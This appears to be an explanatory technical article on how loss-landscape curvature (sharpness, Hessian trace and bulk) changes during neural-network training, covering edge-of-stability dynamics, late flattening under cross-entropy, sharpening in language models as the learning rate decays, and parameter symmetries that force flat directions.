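# Late flattening of the loss landscape in neural-network training, and the degeneracies proposed to explain it

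## Curvature, flat directions and the usual phases of training

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to make the outputs match a set of examples. The training loss, L(θ), is the average penalty over those examples for the gap between the correct answer and the output of the network with parameters θ. The loss landscape is the surface that L forms over all possible parameter settings. In many runs, the curvature of this surface at the current parameters rises for most of training, and in some it then falls near the end. One family of explanations for the late fall starts from degeneracy, which means that some small parameter changes leave the loss unchanged or change it more slowly than quadratically.

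The simplest training method is gradient descent. At each step it takes the gradient ∇L, the vector of slopes of the loss in every parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The number η is the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training example at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is closer to everyday practice, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and so adds noise to each step.

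### A bowl with two curvatures

Most of what follows is already visible with two parameters and the loss

L(x, y) = ½ (10x² + 0.1y²).

This is a long, narrow bowl with its bottom at (0, 0). The loss is 5 one unit from the bottom along x, but only 0.05 one unit along y. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving along one of its eigenvectors changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. In this bowl the eigenvectors lie along the x and y axes, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1.

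The slope along x is 10x, so one step of gradient descent takes x to x − η·10x, which is (1 − 10η)x. Along y the factor is 1 − 0.1η. In general, a step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 0, so the parameter overshoots the minimum but still gets closer to it. If λ exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, and the displacement changes sign and grows at every step. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate for the whole run. With η = 0.19, the factors are −0.9 along x and 0.981 along y, and 50 steps shrink an initial displacement of 1 to about 0.005 along x and 0.38 along y. With η = 0.21, the factor along x is −1.1, and after 50 steps the displacement along x has grown to about 117, while the displacement along y has still shrunk.

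Cohen, Kaur and colleagues give this argument for quadratics of any dimension in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). Momentum, a common variant in which each step keeps part of the previous one, raises the limit. The heavy-ball version with momentum coefficient β diverges when the curvature exceeds (2 + 2β)/η.

Neural-network losses are not quadratic, though near any one point a quadratic with the local Hessian approximates them. There is also an exact statement that needs no quadratic. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, shows that a gradient step d changes the loss by

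−(‖d‖² / 2η) · (2 − ηr),

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The loss falls when r is below 2/η and rises when r is above it. Because r depends on the direction of the step, the loss can keep falling for a while after the largest eigenvalue has passed 2/η. In one network that Cohen and colleagues followed, the error along the steepest direction grew from the moment of crossing, but the loss only spiked some 215 steps later.

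### Sharpness, trace and bulk

A network with a million parameters has a million Hessian eigenvalues, and "curvature" can refer to several summaries of them. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues and measures total curvature. Authors do not always distinguish these terms, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats both the trace and the largest eigenvalue as measures of sharpness.

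Sharpness and the trace can move in opposite directions. If the curvatures of the bowl changed from 10 and 0.1 to 8 and 4, sharpness would fall from 10 to 8 while the trace rose from 10.1 to 12. In a large network, adding just 0.00001 to each of a million eigenvalues adds 10 to the trace and almost nothing to the sharpness. Negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the surface bends downward, also make the trace harder to interpret because they cancel positive ones in the sum. For that reason, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) accepts the trace as an indicator of sharpness only where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that every eigenvalue is above zero. A report that "the landscape flattened" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which measure fell.

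The Hessian eigenvalues of real networks are very unevenly spread. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed every eigenvalue for a network of about 5,000 parameters and found a large group close to zero, called the bulk, and a few large outliers. When they trained networks on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same pattern in an image classifier with 28 million parameters. A direction in parameter space is flat if the Hessian's curvature along it is zero or near zero, and by this measure nearly all directions in such a network are flat.

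### The two parts of the Hessian

The parameters affect the loss only through the network's outputs, and that allows a useful split. For one example and a network with a single output f, differentiating the penalty ℓ(f) twice gives

∇²ℓ = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The first term, averaged over the examples, is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It contains only first derivatives of the network's output, and for the standard losses it has no negative eigenvalues. The second term, called the residual term, contains the second derivatives of the network's output and can have eigenvalues of either sign.

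ℓ′(f) weights the residual term. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², where y is the correct answer, this weight is the error f − y, so the residual term vanishes when the network fits every training example exactly. A zero overall gradient doesn't guarantee that the term vanishes, because the contributions of individual examples can cancel while each error stays well away from zero. Sagun and colleagues point this out, but argue that the term is still negligible near a minimum if the errors are uncorrelated with the network's own curvature.

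Papyan's measurements go against that assumption. In his networks the residual term was never negligible beside the Gauss–Newton matrix, and was sometimes larger. The outliers came from the Gauss–Newton matrix, while most of the bulk came from the residual term. This fits with Cohen and colleagues' finding that the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix is an excellent approximation to the sharpness. Dropping the residual term is therefore fairly safe for a claim about sharpness but risky for a claim about the bulk, at least until the errors are tiny. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) add in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that the term can become small late in training but encodes significant information before then.

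The split also explains part of the bulk. With N examples and one output, the Gauss–Newton matrix is a sum of N matrices that each have a single nonzero eigenvalue. With M parameters, at least M − N of its eigenvalues must therefore be zero, whether or not the network has been trained. For Papyan's classifier, with 50,000 training images and ten outputs per image, at most 500,000 of the matrix's 28 million eigenvalues can be nonzero.

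### The usual sequence

In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) describe four phases that sharpness tends to go through when the learning rate η is constant. Sharpness drops in the first few steps. At larger learning rates, the loss briefly jumps first, and sharpness then drops further. Next, sharpness plateaus, and then it climbs, often for a long time. Finally, it reaches about 2/η and oscillates there.

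The long climb is called progressive sharpening, the tendency of sharpness to rise while gradient descent is stable. Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with steps small enough to stay stable throughout, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. At ordinary learning rates, sharpness reaches the stability limit long before it gets that high. Training then enters the edge of stability, where sharpness hovers near 2/η and the loss fluctuates from step to step but still declines over longer stretches. Gradient descent on the bowl would diverge here, but on a real network it does not, because the curvature changes from place to place and wide swings along the steepest direction move the parameters toward lower sharpness.

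An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that the plateau in sharpness is a limit set by the learning rate, not a natural resting point. They held a network at the edge of stability with η = 2/200, which kept sharpness near 200. When they cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000, sharpness began to climb at once and stopped near 300. A sharpness curve may therefore be level even while training still tends to increase curvature.

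Not every run goes through the whole sequence. Kalra, He and Barkeshli found that some networks with large initial weights never reached the edge, even when the loss fell below 0.00001. In *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) found that sharpening is stronger with more data, more layers and larger batches. In one network that combined the squared loss with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales internal signals, Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop steeply at the start of training and never return to its initial value.

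Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) report in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness under SGD settles below 2/η, and lower still for smaller batches. According to *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), stability under SGD is governed by batch sharpness, the expected curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018), an earlier SGD study, found that the top eigenvalues rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then declined fairly steadily.

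Most of these measurements come from small networks because Hessian eigenvalues take a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) used a measure that needs less computation, critical sharpness, defined as 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. By this measure, progressive sharpening also occurs in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. In smaller language models, curvature (rescaled to suit the optimizer) fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed, so a change in curvature during a scheduled run may just reflect the schedule.

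### What counts as late

"Late" can reasonably mean either after the sharpening phase has ended or once the training loss is near its floor. The two often coincide. When Yoo and colleagues followed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, sharpness levelled off as the loss approached zero. At the edge of stability, however, sharpening can stop while the loss still has far to fall. In classification, "late" can also mean the "terminal phase", which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) defines as everything after the network first classifies all its training examples correctly. The loss can keep shrinking well beyond that point as the network's predictions become more confident, and sharpness typically drops during this phase when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification.

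The number of steps alone is a poor measure of how far training has progressed. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained networks for 200,000 steps each, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. At the lowest rates, sharpness ended below its starting value, and they conclude that progressive sharpening does not always occur. But when they plotted the runs against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the low-rate curves nearly coincided. The slowest runs had completed only the beginning of the same course of training. Their steps were so small that, after 200,000 of them, the runs showed only the early drop in sharpness and the loss had barely changed.

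### Having flat directions and becoming flatter

Finding flat directions at one point in the landscape does not establish progressive flattening, which is a cumulative move toward lower curvature during training. Sagun and colleagues found near-zero eigenvalues at a random starting point as well as at the end of training, so a large bulk of them in a finished network cannot by itself show that training produced it. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) finds large sets of exactly zero eigenvalues across whole regions of parameter space, even at points where the gradient is not zero.

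Whether a direction is flat can depend on how far training has progressed. A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, note that a continuous symmetry guarantees zero curvature along its direction only where the gradient is zero. Such a direction can therefore flatten as training nears a minimum, but the sharpness, which is measured along a different direction, need not change.

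Two small examples separate the claims. Add a third parameter z to the bowl and let the loss ignore it. Every point now has a flat direction, but gradient descent never moves along z, and the sharpness is 10 from the first step to the last. Now take instead

L(x, z) = ½ (1 + z²) x².

Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, so the minima form a line, the simplest case of a valley of minima (a connected set of parameter settings with equal, minimal loss). At each of these points, the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue, for the flat direction along the valley, and one equal to 1 + z². Moving from z = 3 to z = 0 along the valley would reduce the sharpness from 10 to 1 without changing the loss. But the gradient is zero everywhere in the valley, so gradient descent that has reached z = 3 stays there. For the curvature to fall, something else has to move the parameters along the valley toward z = 0.

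## When curvature has been seen to fall late in training, and when it rises

The clearest late falls in sharpness come from classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss. For each example, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, once with cross-entropy and once with the squared loss. They ran full-batch gradient descent until the network classified 99% of the images correctly, and kept the learning rate η so small that sharpness never reached 2/η. For the squared loss they used η = 2/600, so the limit was 600.

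With the squared loss, sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose until training stopped. With cross-entropy, it rose for most of the run and dropped at the end. The data, network and optimiser were the same, so the difference comes from the loss function. The squared-loss run ended at 99% accuracy, so we don't know how sharpness would have changed much later.

Sharpness also drops late in training under gradient flow, approximated with a standard numerical method for differential equations. One set of cross-entropy runs used hidden layers from 32 to 1,024 units wide, with five random starting points for each width. Sharpness rose further in the narrow networks than in the wide ones, and again it dropped at the end. Gradient flow has no batch noise and no finite steps that could overshoot, so this drop happens without either, though both may well cause other declines.

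In these runs, Cohen and colleagues also tracked the Gauss–Newton matrix without its factor ℓ″, which leaves the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the examples. In a network that learned to tell airplanes from automobiles, the top eigenvalue of this matrix rose until the end of training while the sharpness fell. The same happened with all ten CIFAR-10 classes. So the network's outputs were becoming more sensitive to its parameters even as the loss surface got flatter. Sharpness fell because ℓ″, which equals p(1 − p) in the two-class case, drops from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

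*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that sharpness converges to zero if the predicted probabilities of the correct classes converge to 1 and the network's derivatives stay locally bounded. Late in such a run, sharpness is far below 2/η, so a sudden spike in the loss at that stage is not a sign of high curvature. The late spikes in this study, known as slingshots, came from rounding errors and disappeared with 64-bit arithmetic.

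### A thousand epochs past zero error

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, followed a classifier much further into this phase. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. They trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9, using SGD and cross-entropy. Training error reached zero at epoch 140, and they continued training for another 1,000 epochs.

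They measured curvature by searching a small box around the current parameters for the largest increase in the loss, then dividing that increase by 1 + L, where L is the loss at the current parameters. For a small enough box, the result is roughly proportional to the largest Hessian eigenvalue divided by 1 + L. This measure fell from the start of training to epoch 140 and kept falling afterwards. The division by 1 + L can't explain the decline, because a shrinking L makes the result larger.

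By this measure the run had no sharpening phase before the late decline, perhaps because the problem was so easy. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness may rise only a little when the network is shallow or the dataset is small or simple.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the measure fell while the function, by which they mean the classes the network predicts for the training and test images, stayed the same. But the cross-entropy loss was still decreasing over those 1,000 epochs, so the output scores behind the predicted classes must have been changing. Movement along an exactly flat direction would not have changed the loss. The decline in the measure therefore looks more like the cross-entropy effect in Cohen and colleagues' runs than like movement along a valley of minima.

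At epoch 639 they multiplied the weights leading into a layer of ReLU units by 5.9 and divided the weights leading out of it by 5.9. Since a ReLU unit's output grows in proportion to its input, the two changes cancel and the network computes exactly what it did before, but the curvature changes. For example, suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers, with output w₁w₂ and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At every minimum w₁w₂ = 1, and the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². Starting from the minimum at (1, 1), multiplying w₁ by 5.9 and dividing w₂ by 5.9 keeps the product at 1 but raises the sharpness from 2 to about 34.8.

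In the real network, the measure spiked after the rescaling and then fell quickly. The rescaling put the network in a region with steep gradients, so the next few SGD steps changed its predictions before it returned to nearly the same function. In another run, Zhang and colleagues produced a spike without this temporary change in predictions.

The rescaling experiment is more relevant to flat directions than the 1,000-epoch decline, because ordinary training took the network from sharp parameters to much flatter ones that represent almost the same function. But the network was at a sharp setting only because the experimenters had put it there, and the fall brought the measure back toward its usual level. The experiment also doesn't isolate what moved the parameters. The loss was still above zero and had a gradient, SGD was adding noise, and the steps may have been large enough to overshoot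 after the rescaling.

### The bulk can contract while sharpness rises

The few eigenvalues just below the largest tend to behave like it. Cohen and colleagues saw each of them rise and then level off near 2/η at the edge of stability. The bulk of the eigenvalues can behave quite differently.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, a 2016 note by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, tracks the full Hessian spectrum during training on problems small enough for exact calculation. In the simplest problem, networks with 18 to 434 parameters learned to separate two clouds of points in the plane, using gradient descent with a constant learning rate and cross-entropy loss. The eigenvalues increasingly concentrated at zero as training went on, but two outliers remained. Larger networks had more eigenvalues at or near zero but no more outliers, and a network trained with squared loss ended up with the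 same kind of spectrum.

The two outlier eigenvalues depended on the data. When the authors spread the clouds out until they overlapped, these eigenvalues grew by far more than they had varied across more than 5,000 random starting points. This fits the cross-entropy explanation, since a network can't confidently classify points where the clouds overlap.

A shrinking bulk of Hessian eigenvalues counts as progressive flattening, but sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, does not necessarily fall with it. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) examines networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation. Nearly all of their Hessian eigenvalues were zero throughout training. A faint band of moderate eigenvalues decayed toward zero, while the largest eigenvalue rose monotonically in the same runs.

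The bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues may contract simply because the network fits the data better. Papyan traced most of the bulk to one of the Hessian's two parts, the residual term, which shrinks as the errors on individual examples shrink. If that is what happens here, many eigenvalues could move toward zero without the parameters having to move along a valley.

### A peak and a decline under SGD

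With SGD, sharpness can start to fall much earlier in training. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* reports that the ten largest eigenvalues of the loss Hessian peaked early and then declined steadily in two image classifiers, a four-layer convolutional network and a 32-layer residual network (ResNet-32). Both were trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128.

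The trend was less regular when curvature was measured at every iteration early in training. After a rapid initial rise, the eigenvalues alternately fell and rose, and accuracy fluctuated with them. Two measurements taken a few steps apart could have suggested either trend, so establishing a decline requires measurements over many epochs.

The decline does not always last until the end of training. The same study used the top 50 eigenvalues of the ResNet-32 Hessian to approximate its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues) at the epoch with the best validation accuracy and at the final epoch. With an initial learning rate of 0.1, the norm was almost the same at both epochs, 24 and 25. With 0.01 it rose from 272 to 324, and with 0.005 it rose from 678 to 946. The learning rate was cut tenfold whenever the validation loss had failed to improve for 100 epochs,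 and those cuts may have caused the rise.

They also tested how movement along the top eigenvector affects curvature. Starting from a network trained for four epochs, they removed that component from each SGD step. The network reached a similar loss but in a sharper region. When they kept only that component, sharpness fell but the loss rose. So movement along the top eigenvector was holding sharpness down, at least in this early phase.

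Curvature also fell in other measurements on image classifiers. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) computed a separate Hessian for each layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the largest eigenvalue of every layer's Hessian fell over training. *C-Flat++* (2025) measured the largest eigenvalue in continual learning, where new classes arrive in groups. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 67.48 at epoch 50 to 21.07 at epoch 150 with plain SGD. With two methods designed to find flatter regions, it fell from 28.11 to 6.25 and from 18.50 to 2.64 between the same epochs. The experiment was meant to compare training methods, and these figures cover only two points in time.

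It is unclear whether these SGD results show anything beyond the cross-entropy effect. The ResNet-32 runs with a learning rate of 0.01 generally ended with over 99% training accuracy and a cross-entropy loss of around 0.01, and at that stage increasing confidence lowers curvature anyway. Batch noise is another possible cause, and *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) derives a falling Hessian trace from it under certain assumptions. Matching SGD runs with the squared loss would help separate the two causes.

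### Cutting the learning rate

When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate at the edge of stability, sharpness began to climb at once. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* reports mixed results for image classifiers trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 for 10, 20, 40 or 80 epochs and then at 0.01. After the switch, curvature decayed in some runs and grew in those with a short first stage, which also ended with lower validation accuracy.

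*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) reports a fall in curvature. The Hessian of a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters looked sharper before the learning rate was cut at step 40,000 than after. The paper notes that the difference was not transient, since the spectrum was stable over time both before and after the cut.

The timing of the learning-rate cut may explain why these results differ. A lower learning rate raises the limit on curvature, 2/η, so curvature can keep rising if the network still has much to learn. If the network already fits most of its examples, the smaller steps may instead reduce its loss and make its predictions more confident, which lowers cross-entropy curvature. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

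### Language models get sharper as the learning rate decays

Most of the evidence that curvature falls late in training comes from small image classifiers that can fit all their training data. The measurements on large language models mostly show it rising.

Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers pre-trained it on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then trained it on 50 billion tokens from a curated mixture, a stage called mid-training. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps of pre-training and then fell along a cosine curve, and during mid-training it fell linearly to zero. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in pre-training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and all of mid-training.

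Kalra and colleagues had expected this rise, because the edge of stability rises as the learning rate falls. But the OLMo-2 schedule has no long stretch at a constant learning rate, so these checkpoints can't show whether the model would have sharpened without the decay. The smaller language models in the same study did have such a stretch, and their curvature stayed level until the decay began.

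Kalra and colleagues usually need only five or six evaluations of the loss to find critical sharpness. Unlike sharpness, though, it depends on the direction of the next update. For gradient descent on a locally quadratic loss, it equals

(Σ cᵢ² λᵢ) / (Σ cᵢ²),

where λᵢ is the i-th Hessian eigenvalue and cᵢ is the component of the gradient along its eigenvector. This average can never exceed the sharpness, and it can change while the Hessian stays the same. In the bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.1, it is 0.1 if the gradient lies along y, 10 if it lies along x, and 5.05 if the two components are equal.

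The two measures behaved differently in one of the paper's own tests. In a small CIFAR-10 network trained on the full batch, sharpness rose gradually, while critical sharpness hardly moved at first and then jumped to the threshold. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, makes a rise in curvature harder to interpret. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients, and the eigenvalues in the formula become those of a Hessian rescaled in the same way. These eigenvalues can rise just because gradients have become smaller.

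A second study, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion's *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), avoids both problems because its measure depends on neither the update direction nor the optimiser. They added Gaussian noise to all the parameters of a model and measured how much its predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For small noise with variance σ², the average divergence is approximately σ²/2 times the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The measure is therefore closer to total curvature than to sharpness, although they checked on a model with 14 million parameters that it also reflected the true sharpness.

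Rofin and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise rose during pre-training in all five language models they examined. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for a long stretch before it was decayed. In both, sensitivity stayed flat during the constant stretch and rose steeply once the decay began. More training alone did not raise it, and the timing suggests that the lower learning rate did. Rofin and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational and that they can't strictly claim causation. Anything else the developers changed when the decay began could also explain the rise.

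Their interest in curvature comes from catastrophic overtraining, in which a model pre-trained for longer loses more of its general abilities when later fine-tuned on a narrower task. In SmolLM3, this loss of ability also jumped when the learning rate began to decay. They mention further work in which the error from storing weights at lower precision grew during the decay, another sign that the models had become more sensitive to small parameter changes.

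*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds support from a direct measure of curvature, the Hessian trace, estimated by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v. Rofin and colleagues cite it among several works that found sharper regions after the learning rate fell.

Language models are also trained with cross-entropy, so using that loss does not guarantee a late fall in curvature. The difference probably comes from how well the networks fit their training data. In the classifiers, p came close to 1 on almost every training example. A language model typically sees its training text only once, and the next word is often impossible to predict with certainty, so p stays well below 1 for many words and the loss is still far from zero at the end of pre-training.

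### Early softening is a separate effect

Comparing only the first and last sharpness values of a run can make an early fall look like a late one. This problem occurs in two forms in Lee and Lee's learning-rate sweeps.

Lee and Lee trained a two-layer fully connected network, a four-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 images. For the fully connected network they used ten optimisers, most of them with some form of momentum, and collected 338 runs that did not diverge. Momentum makes the effective step larger. With a coefficient of 0.9, the usual heavy-ball method moves about ten times as far as plain SGD when successive gradients agree. Once they corrected for this, the sharpness curves of all ten optimisers nearly coincided until they came close to the edge of stability. The early fall in sharpness therefore depends much more on the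 network and the task than on the optimiser.

In all three architectures, sharpness fell to a minimum while the loss barely changed, then rose as the loss began to drop faster. The runs with the lowest learning rates ended before that rise.

At the highest learning rates, sharpness also ended below its starting value, but here because it started above the stability limit. For example, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 has a stability limit of 20, so sharpness that starts at 50 has to fall to about 20 for training to remain stable. Lee and Lee saw no progressive sharpening in runs where the limit lay below the starting value. Neither this fall nor the one described above happens late in training after a sharpening phase.

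Sharpness also falls early in language-model training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), it was extremely low at initialisation, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. The paper recommends a longer warmup for higher peak learning rates, so that the rate stays low until the period of highest sharpness is over. A similar early drop came before the long rise in OLMo-2 7B.

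*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model of SGD in which sharpness rises over training if the initial weights are small enough and falls if they are large. With the initial weights fixed, smaller target values lead to flattening, and larger ones can lead to sharpening.

### Conditions and direction of change

The table covers the measurements that extend into late training, meaning either close to a full fit or close to the end of the learning-rate schedule. All the language models in it use cross-entropy.

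| Study | Network and data | Loss | Optimiser and learning rate | Curvature measure | Late direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Small fully connected networks, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Cross-entropy | Gradient descent at a small constant rate; gradient flow | Sharpness | Falls at the end, after a long rise |
| Cohen and colleagues | The same | Squared | Gradient descent at a small constant rate | Sharpness | Rises until training stops at 99% accuracy |
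| Zhang and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 40 units, 500 digit images | Cross-entropy | SGD | Largest loss increase in a small box, divided by 1 + L | Falls after zero training error |
| *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* | 18 to 434 parameters, two clouds of points | Cross-entropy | Gradient descent at a constant rate | Full spectrum | Bulk contracts toward zero; two outliers remain |
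| *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* | Convolutional network and ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | SGD at a constant rate of 0.1 | Ten largest eigenvalues | Falls after an early peak |
| *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* | CIFAR-10 classifier | Cross-entropy | SGD, rate cut from 0.1 to 0.01 | Largest eigenvalue and Frobenius norm | Rises after an early cut; can fall after a later one |
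| Kalra and colleagues | Smaller GPT-style language models | Cross-entropy | AdamW (Adam with weight decay); constant rate, then decay | Critical sharpness and rescaled sharpness | Level at the constant rate, then rises |
| Kalra and colleagues | OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | Cross-entropy | AdamW, decaying rate | Critical sharpness | Rises |
| Rofin and colleagues | Five language models, up to 8 billion parameters | Cross-entropy | Decaying rate; in two models, constant first | Sensitivity to parameter noise | Rises; in those two models, only once the decay begins |

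## Exact parameter symmetries and the flat directions they force

Some flat directions at a minimum follow from the network's architecture, whatever the training data. Zhang and colleagues moved along one when they rescaled the weights on either side of a ReLU layer by a factor of 5.9. Any other positive factor would also have left the function unchanged, so the equivalent parameter settings form a continuous curve of constant loss. This curve is an orbit, the set of settings reachable from one starting point through a continuous symmetry.

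### Why a symmetry forces a zero eigenvalue

Let Tₛ be a family of transformations of the parameters, where s sets the strength and T₀ changes nothing. The family is a symmetry if

L(Tₛ(θ)) = L(θ) for every s and every θ.

The generator X(θ) is the initial velocity of θ as s increases from zero. For example, rescaling two weights takes (a, b) to (eˢa, e⁻ˢb), so its generator is (a, −b).

Differentiating the invariance with respect to s, at s = 0, gives

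∇L(θ) · X(θ) = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the orbit at every point. Since this equation holds for all θ, we can differentiate it again, this time with respect to θ. The product rule gives

H(θ) X(θ) = −J(θ)ᵀ ∇L(θ),

where H is the Hessian and J is the matrix of first derivatives of X. At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, the right-hand side vanishes and HX = 0. Unless X is itself zero there, it is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero.

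*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) derives this as a special case of a broader identity, which also covers transformations that change the network's outputs in a known way. If k symmetries have linearly independent generators, the Hessian has at least k zero eigenvalues. The loss can still rise quadratically in every direction that leads off the orbit. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) isolates this curvature by defining an effective Hessian that ignores movement along the orbit. Its eigenvalues can all be positive at a minimum where the ordinary Hessian is degenerate.

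The requirement that X is nonzero matters. The loss ½(ab − 1)² has a critical point at (0, 0), where X is zero because rescaling leaves both parameters unchanged. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it has no flat direction.

### Away from a critical point

The zero eigenvalue can disappear when the gradient is nonzero, even though the loss is constant along each orbit, because the Hessian measures curvature along straight lines and the orbits of rescaling are curved. A straight step along X leaves the orbit, and if the surface slopes there, the loss changes. For example, at (2, 1), the Hessian of ½(ab − 1)² has eigenvalues of about 5.85 and −0.85.

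The identity also bounds the eigenvalue's size. Under rescaling, J only changes signs or removes components, so HX is never longer than the gradient, and the Hessian must have an eigenvalue of size at most ‖∇L‖/‖X‖. In the two-weight example this bound is |ab − 1|. At (1.1, 1) the bound is 0.1, and the eigenvalues are 2.31 and −0.10. Eigenvalues bounded this way shrink near a minimum, which could account for a small part of the late contraction of the bulk, even if the parameters never move along the valley.

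If a symmetry leaves the network's output f unchanged for every input, then ∇f · X = 0 for every example. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the average of the terms ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ, each of which gives zero when it multiplies X, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue along X whether or not the loss gradient is zero. At (2, 1), its eigenvalues are 0 and 5. Any curvature along X away from a minimum therefore comes entirely from the residual term.

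### The main symmetries

**Neuron rescaling.** Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden neuron has its own c, so there is one flat direction per hidden neuron. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, has the same symmetry.

**Matrices between linear layers.** If two weight matrices act in succession with nothing nonlinear between them, only their product W₂W₁ matters. Replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹ preserves the product for any invertible matrix g, which has h² entries if there are h neurons between the layers. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with n inputs and m outputs, a typical orbit (the set of weights reachable this way) has h² dimensions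 if h is no larger than the greater of n and m. For larger h, some choices of g other than the identity leave both matrices unchanged, and the orbit has h(n + m) − nm dimensions.

Purely linear networks are used mostly in theory, but attention layers in language models contain the same structure. In each attention head, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, as do the value and output matrices. For heads of width d, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists a symmetry for each pair, given by an invertible d × d matrix. In a layer with 12 heads of width 64 and a model width of 768, these symmetries give 98,304 flat directions among about 2.36 million attention weights, or 4.2%.

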